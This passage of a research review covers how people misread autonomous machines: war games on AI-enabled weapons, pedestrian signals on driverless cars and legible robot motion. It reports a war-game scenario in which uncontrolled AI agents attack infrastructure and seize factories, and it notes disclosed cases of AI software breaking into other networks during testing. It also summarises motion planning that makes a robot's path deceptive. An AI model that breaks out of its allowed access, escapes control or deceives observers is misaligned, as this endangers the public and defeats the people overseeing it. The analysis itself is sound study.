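5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
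6. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
7. China fired missiles at the Japanese and US fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory.

The US players could see what the lone destroyer was doing but not why. Taking the intentional stance did not help, because they could not infer a sensible goal from one ship outside one port. China may have meant the blockade as a small, controlled step. If so, the US players did not understand that, and China's next step was much more violent.

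It is hard to say how much the AI contributed to this. A Chinese admiral might also have sent one ship, and the Americans might have been just as puzzled. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the game with the same blockade and no AI.

Each side also misjudged what the other would tolerate. The Sasakawa article suggests that China's attacks may have seemed low-risk because the cargo ship and the aircraft had nobody on board. Yet Japan and the United States responded to the loss of the aircraft by sinking a submarine with its crew aboard. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. She says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

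According to the Sasakawa article, RAND concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and extremely likely when those roles are reversed. Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second, which fits China's reaction to losing the submarine. But the side with human decision-makers was the first to kill, so keeping people in charge did not prevent the act that changed the course of the game.

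### Who has to read whom

Deterrence used to involve only people trying to understand other people. RAND argues that autonomous weapons create more ways for misreadings to occur. A machine "reads" a person only in the sense that its software classifies the person's actions.

| Pathway | Example | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| People reading a rival's machines | US players facing the one-ship blockade | The machine's reasoning and settings are hidden |
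| Machines reading people | Software classifying a warship that turns away | Signals of restraint are subtle and depend on context |
| Machines reading machines | Two sides' defences reacting to each other | Errors can build up before anyone steps in |
| People reading their own machines | Patriot crews in 2003 | Operators may not know how the system classifies targets |

Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, gives a financial example of machines reacting to machines. During the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs responded to one another, and the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 9 per cent within minutes. The index recovered in less than an hour, but the damage from an equally short missile exchange could not be undone.

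RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. One reason, according to Sacks (2023) in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, is that designers often program these systems to decide fast and exploit apparent opportunities, so the systems may escalate where a person would hesitate. This is plausible, but a game set in the future is weak evidence for it, because its machines behave as the people running or playing it suppose they would.

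Machines can also be a poor way to send signals. Players in the RAND game changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw his steering wheel out of the window to show that he can't swerve. This works only if the other driver sees him do it. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that a rival cannot readily verify whether an uncrewed craft is autonomous or under remote control, or what rules it follows for opening fire. This may be why China only watched the exercises, though it may also have understood the signal and seen no need to respond.

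People can find a threat more persuasive if they believe it is automatic. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they come to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it.

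This seems to contradict RAND's suggestion that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, but RAND's point is that a government shows it cares about the outcome by putting its own sailors in danger. Schwartz and Horowitz instead varied how the threat would be carried out, and automation removes the chance that a leader might back out of starting a nuclear war. Their respondents learned about the automation from the researchers, however, whereas a real government would have to decide whether to believe Russia about it.

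Sacks applies similar reasoning to a blockade whose weapons fire at any ship that crosses a line. He considers the blockade most stable when the weapons are predictable and the approaching side knows it. If that side doubts them, a captain may sail across the line expecting nothing to happen. Secrecy about how well a weapon works can therefore defeat its purpose.

### An AI-enabled weapon that misfires

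In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a larger game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams, mainly to compare their choices with those of language models. Each team advised the US president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan, in which Chinese maritime militia boats were manoeuvring dangerously close to a US carrier group and had fired on a helicopter.

The navy had a new AI-enabled system that could link the ships' defences, choose targets and, if allowed, fire without further orders. Teams heard that full autonomy would make it 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat. They recommended rules for opening fire, which ranged from holding fire whatever happened to letting the system choose targets and shoot.

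The president decided to use the system whatever the teams recommended. Three days later, a destroyer connected to it fired on the militia boats and caused heavy Chinese casualties. The organisers told the teams that the weapon had not performed as intended, and asked how the United States should respond to China's reaction. They varied three things between teams.

| What varied | One version | Other version | Effect on human teams |
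|---|---|---|---|
| System's accuracy in tests | 70–85% | 95–99% | None found |
| Crew's training | Basic, with little hands-on practice | Extensive, including stressful conditions | None found |
| China's reaction to the misfire | Moves to control the seas and airspace around Taiwan | Condemns the attack, calls for calm and withdraws its boats from the carrier group | Yes |

Forty-eight teams are too few to establish that experts give the same advice about a system that is wrong up to 30 per cent of the time as about one that is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time, which would be worrying if true. If half of the teams heard each accuracy figure, the share choosing a given option would have to differ by nearly 40 percentage points between the two groups for the experiment to detect the difference four times in five.

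The experts' choices were fairly consistent. Teams that chose aggressive options before the misfire had a 94 per cent chance of choosing them again afterwards, compared with a 65 per cent chance of turning aggressive for teams that had chosen restraint. The researchers defined aggression very broadly, including gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo, so the 65 per cent figure does not necessarily mean that most of the cautious teams reacted to the accident with force. Of the options in the second move, only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as de-escalatory.

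Keating, a journalist, played a version of the game from China's side in the autumn of 2025. This time a Chinese system malfunctioned and killed Americans. Every group had chosen to have a person make the final decision to fire, and kept to that choice however dangerous the crisis became. Patriot units, by contrast, used automatic mode against incoming missiles in 1991 and 2003. Keating's fellow players were in a conference room, not under attack, so they could wait for a human decision.

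### Lost drones and claimed malfunctions

In both versions of this game, the players were on the side that owned the weapon and knew it had misfired, and the organisers scripted the victims' reaction. The game therefore doesn't show whether a rival would believe that a machine had malfunctioned. It does suggest that the victims' reaction matters, because the US teams responded differently when China called for calm.

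A government has good reason to doubt a rival that blames a malfunction for a drone attack, because the rival might say the same after a deliberate attack. Suppose the government initially thinks the attack is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. Any rival would blame a malfunction after a real one, but perhaps half would also do so after a deliberate attack. The claim is then only twice as likely from an innocent rival as from a guilty one, so it raises the chance of an accident from 50 to 67 per cent. If the rival instead grounds all its similar drones during the crisis, and an innocent rival is ten times as likely as a guilty one to do this, the chance rises from 50 to 91 per cent.

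CNAS recommends that states create ways to signal that they have lost control of an uncrewed craft. A warning sent before the craft does any damage should be more convincing than an explanation afterwards. Still, a government planning an attack could send a false warning first.

The RAND game provides some evidence about lost drones, but it was not a controlled comparison. The players lost uncrewed craft first and a crewed submarine later, when both sides were already angry. A direct experiment would give officials the same incident at the same point in a crisis and change only whether the aircraft had a pilot. A similar experiment could test the effect of excuses by telling half the officials that the rival blames a malfunction. It should ask them what they believe as well as what they would do, since a government that wants to avoid a war may accept an excuse it does not believe.

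### A cyberattack with no known author

When a machine does harm, people may have to work out who is controlling it before they can consider whether the harm was excusable. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. RAND ran it four times with different participants, 50 in all. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and most of the others were policy analysts.

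The "Robot Insurgency" scenario began with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible, and participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected author | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
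| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| An AI outside anyone's control | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help with a runaway AI. If it wrongly decides that China controls the AI and mobilises, it may make that help impossible to get, because China is unlikely to share information about its networks with a country that is preparing to fight it. The mistake could then start a war with a country that was also under attack.

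Participants looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible for the attack, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted a way to tell whether an attack by an AI was deliberate or accidental. Fear of further attacks made them favour more aggressive action, even though they did not know whom to act against.

In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had begun taking over factories and did not communicate. Participants tried to work out the agents' goals and asked for a better understanding of their "psychology". They had little other evidence to work from, because nobody had given the agents instructions that would explain their actions.

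The organisers chose a scenario about losing control of AI, so the exercise can't be used to estimate how likely such a loss is. The scenario has since come to seem more plausible. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during testing. In those cases, OpenAI and Anthropic were able to identify the software as their own.

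### Backing down or speeding up

CNAS suggests that uncrewed craft can be a stabilising "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. A government that feels it must respond to a provocation can shoot down a drone instead of killing a pilot, and the other government can accept the loss without seeming to abandon its people. In March 2023, for example, a Russian aircraft collided with a US Reaper drone over the Black Sea, causing it to crash, and no fighting followed.

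The same feature can make conflict more likely. Sacks argues that governments may be more willing to launch military operations if they do not expect to lose anyone. They may also be more willing to attack a rival's uncrewed craft, as China was in the RAND game. The overall risk of war depends on how many clashes occur and how likely each one is to escalate to war. If drones triple the number of clashes but make each one a quarter as likely to lead to war, the risk falls by 25 per cent. If each clash is instead half as likely to do so, the risk rises by 50 per cent. A game that begins with a crisis can provide evidence about the likelihood of escalation, but not about how often crises begin.

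Past accidents give some support to the more hopeful view. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) observes that accidents have often increased tensions between countries but have not led to escalation. CNAS agrees that few major wars have started this way, but gives the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin incident as a counterexample. Bad weather and false radar returns helped persuade the United States that North Vietnamese boats were attacking its ships. The attack appears to have been imaginary, but it led to direct US involvement in the war. CNAS adds that the US defence secretary seems to have lied to promote greater involvement, which suggests that an honest mistake is more dangerous when a leader can use it to justify escalation.

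The main opposing argument is about speed. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that AI can accelerate escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also lists machine speed as one way AI could make people more likely to go to war.

Stephen Herzog, a nuclear policy scholar, described to Keating how an efficient machine could leave a rival less time to interpret an attack. In his example, the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventional missile from thousands of miles away, and the launch fails. An AI managing the battle might assign the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. That could make military sense, but it would leave China seconds instead of minutes to judge whether the incoming missile was nuclear. China would be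 more likely to misread the attack even if the AI had done what its designers wanted.

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its game, meaning that a side took a deliberate step without realising how its rival would see it. However, the turning points in the Sasakawa account could have happened at human speed. They were a blockade that made no sense to the other side and attacks on uncrewed craft that provoked more anger than expected. A real incident in the spring of 2026 could also have happened at human speed. According to a CNN report that Biddle cites, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report written with a language model.

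The games are therefore stronger evidence that misreading machines can cause escalation than that fast machines do. Speed may still be the greater danger in a real war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the risk depends on how confident nuclear-armed states are that they could retaliate after a first strike. States that doubt they could have more reason to let machines act quickly.

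### What players reveal and what they can't

Players in a war game have to persuade one another, so they say aloud what they think a machine is doing and which responses they have considered. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, argues that how players reach a decision can be as valuable as the decision itself. The captain of Lion Air flight 610 never mentioned the constant trimming and left no explanation why. In a game, an organiser could have stopped play and asked him. Games can also reveal conflicting aims that nobody had planned for, such as needing China's help while preparing to fight it.

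But organisers influence what players talk about. In "Robot Insurgency" they asked participants who was behind the attack, so it is no surprise that all four groups discussed it. Players may also behave more carefully, or more boldly, than they would in office, because they know nobody will die and the game will end by the afternoon.

A handful of games cannot show how often something would happen in reality. The players in each team influence one another, so the 50 participants in "Robot Insurgency" amount to four groups rather than 50 independent opinions. Some researchers want to run the same game many times, changing one thing at a time, as another article in War on the Rocks proposes. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a series of games in 2023 that moved toward this by randomly varying how much experienced officials knew about a rival's use of AI. Repeating a game makes comparisons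 between groups more reliable without making the invented crisis more typical of real ones.

These games also gave players too much time for studying snap judgements. The teams in Lamparth and colleagues' game planned for the coming week, and the "Robot Insurgency" groups had two hours for two turns. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute. To study decisions made that quickly, researchers would have to put a trained crew in front of its usual displays, set a similar time limit, and include a few friendly aircraft among the simulated missiles.

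## Experiments with signals and readable movement

Many of the misreadings described so far happened because a machine's behaviour gave people little sign of what it would do until it was almost too late. Engineers can design a machine's movements to show its goal early, or they can add a light, a sound or a message. Researchers have tested both approaches, though mostly with robots and driverless cars and in much calmer conditions than those in a cockpit or a missile battery.

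### Predictable and legible movement

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished predictable movement from legible movement. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and correctly.

Their mathematics assumes that people expect machines to be efficient. Every path $\xi$ has a cost $C(\xi)$, such as its length, and the most predictable path to a known goal is the cheapest one:

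$$\xi_{\text{predictable}}=\arg\min_{\xi}C(\xi)$$

Legibility depends on what the observer can infer partway through. Suppose the machine has moved from its start $S$ to a point $x$. Writing $C^*$ for the cost of the cheapest path between two points, the probability that the observer gives to a goal $G$ is

$$P(G\mid\xi_{S\to x})\propto\frac{\exp\left(-C(\xi_{S\to x})-C^*(x\to G)\right)}{\exp\left(-C^*(S\to G)\right)}\,P(G)$$

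The bigger the detour via $x$ would be for a machine heading to $G$, the less likely $G$ becomes. The legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal $G^*$ over the whole movement, which lasts a time $T$:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int_0^T P(G^*\mid\xi_{0\to t})\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt}$$

The weight $T-t$, which *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) gives in its version of the formula, makes early moments count most.

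Suppose two cups stand 10 centimetres apart. A robot's hand starts 60 centimetres back from the midpoint between them and reaches for the cup on the right. If cost is path length in centimetres and the observer has no reason to favour either cup, nearly everything in the second formula cancels. What remains is the difference between the hand's distances from the two cups:

$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{left})}=e^{\,d_{\text{left}}-d_{\text{right}}}$$

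Halfway along a straight path, the hand is 30.1 centimetres from the right cup and 30.9 from the left. The odds that it is reaching for the right cup are only about 2.3 to 1, a probability of 69 per cent. The table compares this path with one that swings out to the right first.

| Distance forward | Straight path: position right of centre | Observer's belief in right cup | Curved path: position right of centre | Observer's belief in right cup |
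|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 cm | 50% | 0 cm | 50% |
| 15 cm | 1.25 cm | 57% | 6 cm | 79% |
| 30 cm | 2.5 cm | 69% | 9 cm | 94% |
| 45 cm | 3.75 cm | 91% | 8 cm | 99% |
| 60 cm | 5 cm | almost 100% | 5 cm | almost 100% |

The straight path is the most predictable, but it scores about 0.63 for legibility, while the curved path scores about 0.78 and is only 1.6 centimetres longer. If the reach takes two seconds, an observer who wants to be 90 per cent sure must wait about 1.5 seconds on the straight path but only 0.8 on the curved one.

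Dragan and colleagues showed people the first part of recorded reaching movements and asked them to guess each movement's goal and rate their confidence. The results confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict.

The formula would give an even wider swing a higher score, because it includes only two cups. A real observer might decide that the arm was reaching for something else or had broken. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore limited how far a movement could depart from the expected one. Exaggeration made the goal easier to recognise within this limit, but beyond it the movement confused people and made them less confident about the goal.

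In a later study, people worked alongside a robot arm and acted on the goal they thought it had. According to *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), legible movement made the work more fluent and gave people a stronger sense of collaboration. Legible movement can also slow the work down. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot controlled an arm together, and the robot moved to show which goal it had inferred. People put in 27 per cent less effort, but the task took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9.

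*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that jitter or sudden replanning can violate people's expectations of a robot even when its goal is clear. It recommends that a robot yield or ask for clarification if its movement cannot resolve ambiguity.

### Passing a robot in a hallway

A pedestrian has to move while working out what a robot will do, whereas someone watching a robot arm reach for a cup can stay still. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway two metres wide while a wheeled robot came the other way. Each person encountered the robot under five control programs.

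One program made the robot's destination as clear as possible, but this was little use because the robot could only be going to the other end of the hallway. People needed to know which side it would pass on, and three other programs showed that. A second group of 45 people tried three of the programs while listening to a spoken passage and answering questions about it on a phone.

For each encounter, the researchers identified the moment from which the two stayed on course to pass with at least 0.8 metres between their centres. They then measured how long this was before the two were closest.

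| What the robot did | Undistracted people | Distracted people |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated the passing side that was already emerging | 1.63 s | 2.35 s |
| Showed a side chosen to suit the person's likely path | 1.16 s | 1.78 s |
| Showed a side chosen at random | 1.22 s | not tested |
| Only avoided collisions | 0.28 s | 0.81 s |
| Showed its destination | 0.08 s | not tested |

Showing the passing side helped even when the robot chose it at random, so the benefit did not come only from following local custom. But the measure depends on both parties' movements, so a robot that swerves early will improve the figure even if the person has understood nothing. Goyal and colleagues asked people whether they had been able to tell quickly where the robot was going. The answers did not differ significantly between programs, but this may have been the wrong question to ask about a hallway.

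The advantage lasted under distraction, though the second task was fairly easy, and 91 per cent of the distracted group answered every question correctly. This group also walked more slowly, which may partly explain why their times were longer with all three programs. The robot moved at 0.33 metres per second, so nobody had to get out of its way quickly.

### Lights, speech and gestures on a robot

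*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a wheeled robot to signal what it was doing: a strip of lights on its base that changed colour or pattern, and a small humanoid robot mounted on top that spoke, pointed and turned its head. The researchers showed videos to 97 people online and demonstrated the real robot to 139 visitors at a museum in Munich.

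Across both settings, 77 per cent of answers were correct when speech and gestures signalled a turn, compared with 33 per cent for the light signal, a yellow sweep modelled on a car's indicator. Speech and gestures also did better than lights at signalling a request for attention (85 per cent against 39) and an error (91 against 77). The red error light probably did fairly well because people already associate red with faults.

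The lights gave the same red pulse for an internal fault and for an object blocking the robot's path. A bystander who correctly read the pulse as "error" would not know whether to keep away from a faulty machine or move a box. When the robot said that the way was blocked and asked for help, only 54 per cent classed the message as an error, against 77 per cent for the light. When the researchers removed the speech and left only the gestures, the figure fell to 28 per cent, and some people took the gestures for a request for attention.

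On average, 65 per cent of answers were correct online, but only 35 per cent were correct in the museum. Schreiter and colleagues suggest that noise, distractions and different viewing angles made the signals harder to read. Online participants could also replay the videos. If replaying accounts for much of the difference, video studies will overestimate how well signals work for people who see them only once.

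One drawback of speech is that it takes time. "Turning left" takes about a second to say, and the message about the blocked path takes several. A pedestrian with two seconds to respond could lose much of that time listening.

### A light that promised a stop

In the best-known test of overtrust in an external signal, a driverless car's light came on but the car did not stop. For *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020), 60 people made 50 crossings each in a simulator at the University of Leeds, where they could walk freely in a room with the street projected around them. They decided whether to cross a single-lane road in front of a car that came round a corner at 48 kilometres an hour.

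The car had a bright, pulsing white light band. The consent form stated that the car was yielding if the light was on, and that it might or might not yield if the light was off. For half the participants, the light came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the others, one second after.

People trusted the car more, felt less at risk and stepped out sooner when the light was on, as its designers intended. Those who saw the light before the car braked crossed earliest.

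On the 37th crossing, the light came on but the car kept going at the same speed. For their analysis of the whole experiment, the researchers excluded seven people who had often walked in front of cars that did not stop, which left 53.

| Group | In the road when the car passed, first failure | In the road when the car passed, second failure |
|---|---|---|
| Light normally came on before braking | 10 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
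| Light normally came on after braking | 9 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

The light was almost certainly why so many people were in the road during the failure trial. Each person had already faced 12 cars that showed no light and did not stop, and only four people had been in the road when one of those cars passed. The car in the failure trial moved the same way but showed the light, and 19 people were in the road. Some were more than a metre out, and the simulated car hit them.

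Pedestrians had very little time to correct the mistake. The light came on when the car was 38 metres away, a distance it would cover in 2.8 seconds at that speed. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second needs three seconds to cross the 4.2-metre road, so anyone who set off at once had to notice the problem and step back.

For the first second, a car that was going to stop and one that was not would have looked the same to people who were used to seeing the light before the braking, as they did to the drivers on the test track. The other group had always seen the car slowing by the time the light came on, so its steady speed should have looked wrong immediately. Yet about 36 per cent of each group ended up in the road. This suggests that many people were not checking the light against the car's movement, although the groups were small enough that a fairly large difference between them could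 have gone undetected.

Participants had good reason to believe the light, because it had been right all 18 times and the researchers had explained what it meant. Their mistake was acting on it without watching the car.

Trust fell to about 2 on a ten-point scale after the failure, then largely recovered on the next crossings. None of the people used to the early light were in the road at the second failure. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that this group had learned to wait and check. They suggest the other group could not do this and still benefit from the signal, because the late light came on too soon before the car stopped. The researchers had predicted the opposite, so another experiment would need to confirm this result.

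### Braking for someone else

A pedestrian can see that a car is braking and still be wrong about why. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues tested this with 30 people in virtual-reality headsets (*Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, 2024). They excluded one person, whom the car had hit in 17 of 18 trials of one kind.

Two cars approached, and participants could cross between them. The first drove past and joined a queue at a red traffic light 34 metres further on. The second began to brake at the same moment in every trial. In 80 per cent of trials it stopped for the pedestrian. In the rest it was slowing to join the queue and would drive through the crossing point without stopping.

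The two kinds of braking looked similar at first. After one second, the yielding car was travelling at 11.0 metres per second and the other at 11.9. In some trials the car also flashed its headlights or showed a pulsing cyan band. Both signals came on whenever the car braked, so they did not show whom it was braking for. The researchers did not explain either signal.

Nearly half the time, people crossed as soon as the gap opened, while the car was still about 40 metres away. In many other cases, they waited until it had almost stopped. The most informative crossings happened when the car was 6 to 39 metres away and people couldn't yet tell what it would do.

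| Signal | Crossed at 6–39 m, car yielding | Crossed at 6–39 m, car joining queue | Collisions in 174 queue trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 2 |
| Pulsing cyan band | 21% | 7% | 1 |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% | 11 |

Participants crossed about twice as often when the car was yielding, so they could partly tell the two kinds of braking apart. Flashing headlights made them more willing to cross in both cases. British drivers commonly flash their headlights to give way, though the official rules do not allow it, so participants probably already associated the signal with yielding. They treated the flash as evidence that the car was stopping for them, but in this experiment the car was equally likely to flash whether or not it was yielding.

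Only five people accounted for all 14 collisions, and 13 of these happened in the first two of the three blocks of trials. People became more cautious with experience. Crossing in front of the car is imperfect evidence that someone misread it, because they may realise that it is heading for the queue and think they still have time to cross.

### What explanation changes

The band that Lee and colleagues left unexplained had almost no effect, while the one that Kaleefathullah and colleagues explained made people cross sooner and led about a third of them to step into the path of a car. The bands differed in colour and brightness, and the tests used different equipment, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference in results. But the flashing headlights, whose meaning people already knew, also had a strong effect. People seem to need to know what a signal means before it can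 save them time, but the same knowledge makes the signal dangerous when it is wrong or meant for someone else.

Training people to understand a signal is therefore not enough. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend also teaching pedestrians its limits, for example that a car may be signalling to someone else. Their participants learned caution from a simulated near miss or collision, a method that could not be used on the street. Instructions did not prevent crashes on the test track, so a leaflet about pedestrian signals might not help much either.

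### Signals compared with plain braking

A car's movement usually affects people's decisions to cross more than any detail of its light does. *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* found that the time gap in front of a car travelling at constant speed affected these decisions more than the size, pattern or animation speed of its light did.

Braking also has a physical advantage over a light as evidence, because it shortens the distance the car needs to stop and a light does not. A car travelling at 13.4 metres per second needs about 18 metres to stop if it slows by 5 metres per second every second. Once it has slowed to 5 metres per second, it needs only 2.5 metres, so it is less dangerous whatever its software does next.

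A light is most useful before the car starts braking, because it can show a decision that the car's movement does not yet reveal. But at that point pedestrians cannot check the light against the movement. Once the car is visibly slowing, they can check it easily, but it gives them less new information.

Engineers can instead make a car brake earlier. In the Leeds simulator, the car began to brake either 43 or 33 metres from the pedestrian and stopped at the same place in both cases. When it began at 43 metres, it showed the first sign of yielding about 0.75 seconds sooner and stopped about 0.75 seconds later. Passengers would hardly notice one such delay, but the delays would add up if the car braked early at every crossing. The earlier braking was also gentler (2.24 metres per second squared instead of 2.99), so pedestrians might need longer to notice it.

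### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Field trials are less common than simulator studies, and some suggest that people manage without new signals. *eHMI*, a review of research on external signals, describes a trial on a real road in which everyone crossed without hesitation even though the vehicle showed no signal. It also reports that people on a Dutch campus felt safe around automated shuttles but distrusted them when crossing where there were no markings. The markings may have reassured them more than the shuttles did.

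People who cross without hesitation may not have read the vehicle correctly. They may have assumed that the organisers would not let it hit them, or they may have had plenty of room to cross. Field researchers can't send a real car showing a false "yielding" light at a pedestrian, so the main evidence on overtrust has to come from simulators.

In *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth studied 21 people over three sessions in a controlled outdoor setting with two signal designs. Repeated sessions matter because people may follow a signal without thinking by the third session, even if it was unfamiliar in the first.

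Eisele (2025), in *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, notes that researchers still disagree about whether automated vehicles need new signals. A systematic review, *Pedestrians’ Interaction with eHMI-equipped Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), stresses the need for standard designs. Without them, results are hard to combine, because a yellow sweep on one vehicle and a white pulse on another may mean different things. The studies also measure different outcomes. A signal that makes people cross sooner counts as a success if the aim is smooth traffic, but crossing sooner is not safer if the car fails to stop.

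### Several people, several cars

A light that means "I am yielding" does not show whom the car is yielding to. Suppose a car is slowing for a woman at a crossing, and a man 15 metres nearer to the car sees the light and steps out. The signal is accurate and the car is working as designed, but he has misread where it will stop. The failure trial by Kaleefathullah and colleagues represents both a malfunction and this case, since a car might signal to somebody further down the road.

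A sign showing where the car will stop would suit both people better than an invitation to cross. The man would still have to see it and judge the distance correctly, which takes longer than noticing that a light is on.

The reverse problem arises when several cars signal to one pedestrian. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) warns of contradictory signals and extra mental load, and reports a virtual reality test of a proposed remedy with 32 people. The vehicles shared information so they could show one consistent message. Wilbrink and Oehl, in *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles*, compared lights on the vehicles with augmented reality, which adds computer images to a person's view. Augmented reality could in principle give each person a separate message, but only people wearing the equipment would see it.

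Linking the automated cars would not help with an ordinary car in the next lane. A pedestrian who watches one car's light may also look less at other traffic. Yang argues in *Optimizing external human-machine interfaces for pedestrian-autonomous vehicle interactions through mental workload analysis* that processing a signal can use up attention that people need for other cues. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) uses eye tracking to study this kind of interference on multi-lane streets.

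### Movement that misleads

In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) extended the formulas for making a robot's movement easy to read so that they could also make it misleading. The robot chooses a path that makes a false goal seem likely, rather than one that makes its true goal seem likely early on.

In the example with the cups, suppose the arm mirrors the curved path, swinging left for the first half of its reach. By then the observer is 94 per cent sure that it is reaching for the left cup. The arm then cuts across to the right one. Its path is about 4.4 centimetres, or 7 per cent, longer than the straight one, so deception can take little extra movement.

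A robot may also have several observers, and *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) deals with planning movements that only some of them can read. A military drone might use such a path to show its goal to its own side while hiding it from an enemy. An opponent who knows this is possible should give less weight to what a drone's path seems to show, so even a path that reflects the drone's real goal would be less informative.

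Deception is a smaller worry on ordinary streets, where a car's owner has little to gain from misleading pedestrians about whether it will stop. Someone who took control of the car might have a reason to mislead them, and could fake a light signal much more easily than braking. Accidental deception is probably more common, as when a car slowing for a side street seems to be yielding.

### Time limits and second tasks

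Few of these experiments put people under time pressure. Goyal and colleagues added a real second task but no deadline. *eHMI for All* (2026) tested 40 people as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in virtual reality, with several levels of distraction. *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions* (Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio, 2022) varied time pressure on pedestrians facing vehicles with external signals, but tested only 18 people. *Over time and under pressure* compared 30 pedestrians with and without time pressure, and also varied the vehicle's size and distance, the slope of the road and the weather.

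Even when crossing experiments include time pressure, it is usually a reason to hurry across. A pedestrian late for a train can still wait on the kerb when in doubt and lose only a few seconds. In an emergency, the person is already in the machine's path, and waiting may be the worst choice. Kaleefathullah and colleagues' failure trial came closest to this, because participants who stepped out had less than three seconds to save themselves. But they had started from a safe place and knew that a car was coming and from which side.

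Participants in both Leeds experiments were at most 36 years old and had nothing to distract them. People who are older, or carrying a child, or talking on the phone might miss the light. A false signal then wouldn't mislead them, but they also wouldn't benefit from a true one.

Most of the car signals in these studies showed that a car was yielding. A person already in the road would benefit more from an early warning that a car was not yielding. To test such a warning, researchers could start participants in the middle of a simulated road and give them a second task. The car would fail to slow in a few of many trials. Half the participants would see the warning as soon as the car could no longer stop in time, and researchers could compare how many in each group got out of the way.

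## Signals in service, and which past incidents they could have changed

Researchers mostly test signals that show what a machine will do next, such as a light that means a car will stop. By the end of 2026, most new signals and communication channels in service had other purposes, such as showing that a car was driving itself or connecting a police officer to the company responsible for the car.

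### Turquoise lamps

A car that drives itself only some of the time looks the same whether a person or software is in control. Mercedes-Benz has therefore fitted test cars with turquoise lamps that come on while a Level 3 system is driving. The industry calls them automated driving system (ADS) marker lamps.

The German motoring club ADAC (2025) supports such lamps because drivers often use eye contact and gestures to settle who goes first. When a car is driving itself, a wave from the person in the driver's seat doesn't affect what the car does, so a cyclist who relies on the wave has mistaken who is in control. The lamps also help police. California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024) reminds officers that the person in the seat is not legally the driver while the system is on, so a man reading at the wheel may not be breaking the law.

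An observer who knows what the lamp's colour means can tell at a glance whether a person or the car is driving, before anything goes wrong. This can change what a pedestrian expects of the car, but it gives her no evidence about whether the car will stop for her.

California's two-year permit covers only test cars with a Mercedes employee in the driver's seat, and Mercedes must disable the lamps if the state doesn't renew it. Nevada allows the lamps on production cars from model year 2026, according to Mercedes-Benz. Mercedes-Benz's *Automated driving in Germany* (2025) reports that Germany has approved them for testing until July 2028.

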